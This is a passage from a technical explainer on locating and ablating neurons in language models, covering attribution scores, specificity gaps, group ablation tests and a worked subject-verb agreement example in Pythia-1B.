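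These edits also made the model worse at other tasks. With any of the attribution rankings, the edits for hate and crime made the model refuse at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. But refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88% on a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, and accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. After the medical and legal edits that zeroed about 10% of the rows, the model could not solve any of the maths problems.

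Integrated gradients also found rows that made the model refuse, but most differed from those found by relevance propagation. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of rows on both lists by the number on either. The index was between 3% and 6%, so each list shared about 6 to 11% of its rows with the other. For relevance propagation and a random list, the index was about 0.5%. They conclude that many different sets of rows can produce refusal, and that neither list is "the" mechanism.

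When several sets of neurons can each produce a behaviour, an engineer who wants to add that behaviour can use any of them. Removing it is harder, because changing the neurons on a list that contains only one of the sets could leave the others intact.

The better method depended on the model. Integrated gradients did better in nine out of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the better method varied with the kind of request, although Eswar and colleagues elsewhere describe relevance propagation as ahead on Qwen3-8B. They attribute the reversal to architecture, and argue that a method works best when it gives weight to the layers that determine whether a model refuses. But results also differed between the small and large Llama models, which belong to the same family, so size may matter as much as architecture.

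An engineer therefore shouldn't choose a score for a new model just because it worked well on another, and it is safer to use more than one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing only the rows that integrated gradients and relevance propagation both ranked in the bottom 30% gave a perplexity of 10.7, compared with 97.8 and 830 when each score's bottom 30% was removed separately. Some of that improvement may come from removing fewer rows, but the result still suggests keeping a neuron on the shortlist unless both scores rank it low.

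### Learning the ranking

Another option is to learn the scores by training, as Arora and colleagues do in Matryoshka Attribution. They show that if training stopped after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores would equal a version of integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues extended the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to single neurons, scoring each neuron separately at each word of the prompt. On the benchmark's own metric, their method, which learns the scores, beat integrated gradients and the other methods they tried. However, that metric gives most of its weight to large sets of components, and even a random order scores about 0.25 on it. Their alternative metric gives more weight to the small sets needed for a repair. On that metric, integrated gradients came close to the learned scores and beat them for some types of component. Using small sets more often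 in training put the learned scores ahead, but made them do somewhat worse on the first metric.

In their comparison of rankings for whole components, the learned scores and the weaker gradient methods largely agreed about attention heads but disagreed about the MLP layers, which contain the hidden neurons. This disagreement is a reason for caution when looking for neurons.

Learning takes 5,000 training steps for each single-neuron task, and every step needs at least one forward and one backward pass, which is far more passes than a gradient score needs but far fewer than ablating every neuron. The training selects components that are enough to preserve a behaviour, so it is unlikely to rank the second of two interchangeable backdoor neurons highly, although a repair would have to disable both.

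### Neurons that other tasks need

A neuron that is necessary for a defect can also be necessary for many other things the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often this happens in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, logic puzzles and multiple-choice science questions.

They scored the neurons with RelP and with a version of integrated gradients adapted to pairs of prompts. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they listed the top 10% of neurons. They then kept the neurons that appeared on at least half of the lists, set them to zero, and measured accuracy on new examples of all six tasks. Their measure of specificity is

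specificity gap = accuracy lost on the task itself − average accuracy lost when removing another task's neurons

If removing the addition neurons lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the neurons for the other five tasks lowers it by 25 points on average, the gap is 35 points. A gap of zero would mean that the addition neurons matter no more to addition than the other tasks' neurons do on average.

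The average gap was 29.4 points for neurons chosen by integrated gradients and 26.8 for those chosen by RelP. When Li and Subramani repeated this with whole attention heads and MLP layers, the gaps were only 0.7 and 5.4 points, because the same few MLP layers appeared on nearly every list. Single neurons are therefore much better targets for repair than whole layers.

These neurons are not perfectly specific to one task, though. In the smallest Gemma model, removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy to zero on addition and by 55 to 72% on three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26 to 31%.

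The lists also varied a lot between examples of the same task. On a typical example's list, only about 4% of the neurons were among those that appeared on at least half the lists. In one task, the model had to name the person who receives an object in a sentence about two people, and removing the neurons that recurred across examples didn't affect its accuracy. Li and Subramani studied this task in one model, but instead of neurons they used directions in the activations that a second network had learned to pick out. They concluded that the directions shared across examples represent the sentence template, while those that select the name change from one sentence to the next. An engineer who averages scores over many similar prompts could therefore end up with a shortlist of neurons that represent the template rather than those that select the name.

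Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 for neurons chosen by integrated gradients and 0.80 for those chosen by RelP. The specificity gaps were somewhat larger with mean ablation, at 36.1 and 30.7 points. The choice of ablation therefore made little difference to their conclusions about sets of hundreds or thousands of neurons. It could still matter for a single neuron whose mean is far from zero, since such differences may average out over a large set.

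Onami and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, where suppressing the neurons for any one task ruined performance on almost all seven. Li and Subramani, by contrast, found their largest specificity gaps for neurons in Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. Their scoring methods may explain the difference. Onami and colleagues multiplied activation by gradient, which gives a neuron that the model needs for every answer a high score on every task. Li and Subramani compared pairs of similar prompts with different answers, so a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scored zero.

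The shared neurons in the seven models support this explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons in the top 0.5% were the same for all seven tasks. After excluding the shared neurons, Onami and colleagues found that suppressing the rest harmed performance only on the task for which they ranked high. An engineer can do the same for a defect by scoring the neurons on a few unrelated tasks and setting aside those that rank high on all of them.

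### Screening and confirming

These results suggest a procedure for a model too large to ablate neuron by neuron. An earlier section's model, which continued "The nurse said that" with "she" much more often than "he", can serve as an example.

The engineer first defines a measure of the defect and splits the prompts in half. The measure could be the log probability of "she" minus that of "he", compared between "nurse" and a contrasting word. The engineer uses one half of the prompts to choose neurons and sets aside the other, which has different occupations and sentence structures, until the end.

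Next, the engineer screens the neurons by calculating two gradient scores whose errors are likely to differ, such as attribution patching and RelP, and shortlisting every neuron that ranks high on either. The neuron lists from Li and Subramani's two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.16. With that much overlap, two lists of 600 neurons would give a combined shortlist of about 1,030.

The engineer then ablates each shortlisted neuron, which takes about 103,000 forward passes on 100 prompts. Mean ablation or patching from the contrasting prompt is better here than zero ablation, for the reasons given earlier. Some neurons' effects may be too small to distinguish from rounding errors, as Mishra found, and those neurons are better tested in groups.

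Group tests are necessary because one neuron can make up for the loss of another. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this with six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". They removed all the other neurons in the six layers containing this group, except a few that are active on most prompts. They then removed members of the group and measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities for the next word stay the same.

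| Neurons removed from the group | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

All six neurons, even the strongest, would look useless if ablated one at a time. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

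Six neurons have only 64 possible subsets, so Shilov and colleagues could test them all, but 30 neurons have over a billion. An engineer with a longer list can remove the top 10 neurons together, then the top 30, 100 and 300, and then test pairs among the most promising. Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 neurons on 100 prompts takes 122,500 forward passes, about as many as the single-neuron ablations.

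The effect of ablating a group of neurons means little without a comparison to random neurons from the same layers. If the group has 12 neurons in layer 20 and 3 in layer 25, the engineer repeatedly ablates 12 random neurons from layer 20 and 3 from layer 25. Li and Subramani matched their random sets by size and type but not by layer, so some of the effect they measured could come from choosing influential layers. Eswar and colleagues used the stricter control of matching by layer, which rules out this explanation.

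The engineer also has to measure the harm to other abilities, such as grammar, answering factual questions and maths. One set of harmless prompts isn't enough, because the refusal edits looked precise on the matched prompts but much less precise on the harder ones.

Finally, the engineer tests the surviving neurons on the unused prompts. Any search through hundreds of neurons and groups will turn up a few that seem to work by chance, and testing on new prompts is the simplest way to identify them. Experiments by Hase and colleagues showed that even a confirmed cause may not be the best place to edit.

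The procedure can't recover neurons that the gradient scores rank too low. Shilov and colleagues tested this on 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had linked to addition. The 40 neurons with the highest gradient scores in that layer included only 17 of the 28, so an engineer who tested only those 40 would miss the other 11. The gradient did better on questions about weekdays, where it found 14 of 15. An earlier method had picked the reference neurons by the direction of their outgoing weights, so a few of the missing ones may have had little effect on these prompts.

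A longer shortlist would catch some of the missing neurons, and corrected scores such as AtP* and RelP would catch others. To find the rest, the engineer has to ablate neurons that did not rank highly on any score. Kramár and colleagues' random-subset check does this and gives an upper bound on how large a missed effect could be.

### An example: verbs and their subjects

Yao and colleagues followed most of this procedure when they looked for the neurons that make a language model write "the key to the cabinet is" but "the keys to the cabinet are". The search works the same way even though this behavior isn't a defect. They used Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with 8,192 hidden neurons and 8 attention heads.

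They built 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and kept another 192 pairs for the final test. Their measure, the agreement gap G, is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. G averaged 3.48 on the test sentences, which corresponds to the correct verb being about 32 times as likely as the incorrect one.

The model has only 128 attention heads, so they could intervene on every one without needing gradients. One head in layer 13 carried most of the information about grammatical number from the subject to the verb. The 131,072 hidden neurons were too many to test this way, so they used RelP to rank them. They took the most promising neurons and added a few they had found earlier by looking for neurons that write along the activation direction that represents number. This gave 21 candidates.

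They then removed candidates from the set one at a time and discarded the three whose absence made almost no difference. Of the remaining 18 neurons, ten act at the subject, before the head, and eight act where the model predicts the verb, after the head.

To test the final set, they ran two interventions on the 18 neurons and the head together. The first was mean ablation:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

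The second was activation patching from the other sentence in the pair, so that a sentence about one key got the activations for several. This changed G to −2.29. Replacing the subject itself would change it to −3.48, so

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

Doing the same to the head and all the neurons in the relevant layers, about 6,000 times as many, gave 83% and 88%. The small set therefore captures nearly everything that passes through this part of the model.

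These percentages are weaker evidence for the neurons than they seem, because the head alone scored 67% and 68%, and adding the 18 neurons raised the results by only 11 and 15 points. Better evidence comes from an earlier point in training, when about 20 of the highest-ranked neurons at the subject, without the head, accounted for half of the effect on both tests.

Yao and colleagues also tested the set on sentence structures they hadn't used in the search. Necessity ranged from 67 to 86% and sufficiency from 78 to 89%. On 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, necessity was 73% and sufficiency was 82%. The set failed on sentences with an added adverb, so it doesn't cover every way the model matches verbs to subjects. Their main results don't compare the 18 neurons with random ones from the same layers, or show whether removing the 18 harms other abilities.

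If subject-verb agreement were a defect, a repair would have to cover more than the neurons they selected. They dropped three neurons as redundant, which makes sense for a compact description of how the model works, but a repair should keep in the set any neuron that could take over when the others are gone. After they ablated the whole set, G was still 0.76, so the model remained about twice as likely to choose the correct verb as the incorrect one. A second attention head in the last layer carries some of the same information, and a repair would have to deal with that head too.
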